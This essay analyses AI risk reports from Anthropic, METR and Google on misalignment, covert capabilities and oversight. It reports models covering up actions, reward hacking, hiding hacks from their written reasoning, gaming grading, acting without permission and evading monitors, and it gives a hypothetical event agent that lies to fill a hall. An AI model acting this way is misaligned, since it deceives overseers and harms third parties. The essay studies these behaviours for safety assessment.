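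Anthropic has become more concerned about misconduct in pursuit of a task. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, the known problems were mainly overeagerness and aggressive pursuit of strongly worded goals from users, which Anthropic thought unlikely to contribute to any of the eight routes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, reported that the model was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases covered up what they were doing. Anthropic still saw no significant increase in the risk of serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

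Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed in mid-July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. It distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment Anthropic may have missed, and misalignment across many situations from misalignment that depends on context. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't get around the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, because Anthropic often argues that it would have noticed any severe misalignment.

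So this assessment also relies on the models having no dangerous lasting goals, with their limited abilities as further support, and not on an absence of planning. Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. The models may be better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and propensities might change suddenly as they get larger. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

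METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put even more weight on capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

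METR's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on models being disinclined to plan or lacking lasting goals, so it holds up better under elicitation than an argument from default behaviour would. However, it will stop holding as models improve. The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't independently check how well the company had elicited the models' abilities. Anthropic could redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

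There are already signs that arguments from limited ability may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the same models were speeding up AI research, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing it would show that the models were approaching one of the limits that developers treat as a warning, not that they could carry out a secret plan.

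### Misuse and misalignment

If the event agent cheats its suppliers because an operator told it to, the operator is misusing it, but if it cheats them when nobody wanted it to, the agent is misaligned. Elicited planning often falls between misuse and misalignment. For example, an organiser might demand a full hall "whatever it takes", and the agent might then advertise a speaker who never agreed to come. The organiser chose the goal and told the agent to ignore other considerations, but the agent chose to lie.

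Assessments tend to treat misuse and misalignment separately. The Opus 4.6 report leaves out threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts for misuse and for loss of control. This is sensible because the remedies differ: developers can fight misuse by refusing requests and closing accounts, but those measures don't fix a model that pursues harmless goals by harmful means. However, cases in between may get too little attention in both parts. A useful test for them is whether the operator would have approved of the action after seeing exactly what it involved.

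The same test result can also imply different levels of risk from misuse and misalignment. At the 18% success rate on SHADE-Arena, if attempts are independent, a model with a secret goal of its own would have only a 0.6% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and a visible failure could lead people to investigate. But an operator who wants the model to do something covert to a third party may be able to keep trying, and ten attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success.

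### When overseers can read the plan

Overseers can at least read explicit plans, and models usually have to make long plans explicit because their latent planning is limited. A prompt that makes a model write a detailed plan may therefore make it both more capable and easier to oversee.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about Opus 4.6. The company has little confidence that any frontier model fully reports its reasoning, since models often leave out important information. But if a topic never appears legibly in the reasoning text, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. To check for hidden meanings in the wording, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a code that the paraphrase would have destroyed.

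In one small exception, Opus 4.6 did slightly better on some problems when it could process meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", before answering. It must have used the extra forward passes for computation that the text didn't show. Anthropic thinks this poses much less risk than ordinary written reasoning because the computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, with little chance for one step to build on another.

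Readable reasoning is fragile, though, because training can make a model stop mentioning things that it still does. Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

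An overseer who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking, when it had probably grown. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the thoughts into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The exact percentages come from one small run and may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is easy to understand. An agent that loses points whenever it writes "I'll invent some registrations" can avoid the penalty by no longer inventing them or by no longer writing the sentence, and the second may be easier to learn. Google uses the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

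Avoiding direct penalties on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep the model from leaving things out of it. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts written by older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic considers this the main indirect pressure on how Opus 4.6's reasoning looks. A habit of omission could in principle pass from one generation of models to the next without anyone intending it.

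A model might also be able to control its reasoning text when asked. Cheng points to results from CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model could have this ability without planning in secret, and may never use it to hide anything. But it is another ability that a model might not show until prompted, and it would make the others harder to detect, because reading the reasoning text is a main way to detect them.

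Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The test result is somewhat reassuring, but like any clean result, it mostly covers the temptations that the testers thought of.

### Prompting it off

A prompt can sometimes suppress behaviour that another prompt elicits. The Qwen3 models Hoscilowicz tested mostly stopped using the worrying strategies when the prompt ended by requiring compliance. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. Better prompting partly fixed this in coding work, and Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, accordingly. But prompting didn't reduce the behaviour when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

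Planning that comes from a prompt also spreads less easily than planning that comes from a lasting goal. If something unusual in one conversation makes a model take on a dangerous goal, other copies won't share that goal unless the information reaches them. Anthropic argues that the available channels, such as code changes and internal messages, carry plain text that people or automatic monitors can read. Someone would probably notice a complicated plan that spread to hundreds of copies over several days. This partly answers Christiano's worry about a failure that spreads like a virus. The argument is weaker outside the company, where Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond reports from users and researchers.

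Whether the off switch works also depends on who controls the prompt. Suppose a developer finds that adding one sentence to the prompt cuts misconduct in pushed runs from 60% to 5%. Suppose also that 500 of 1,000 pushed runs come from careless operators who leave the sentence in, and the other 500 from people who delete it. Misconduct in the first group falls from 300 cases to 25, but the second group still produces 300.
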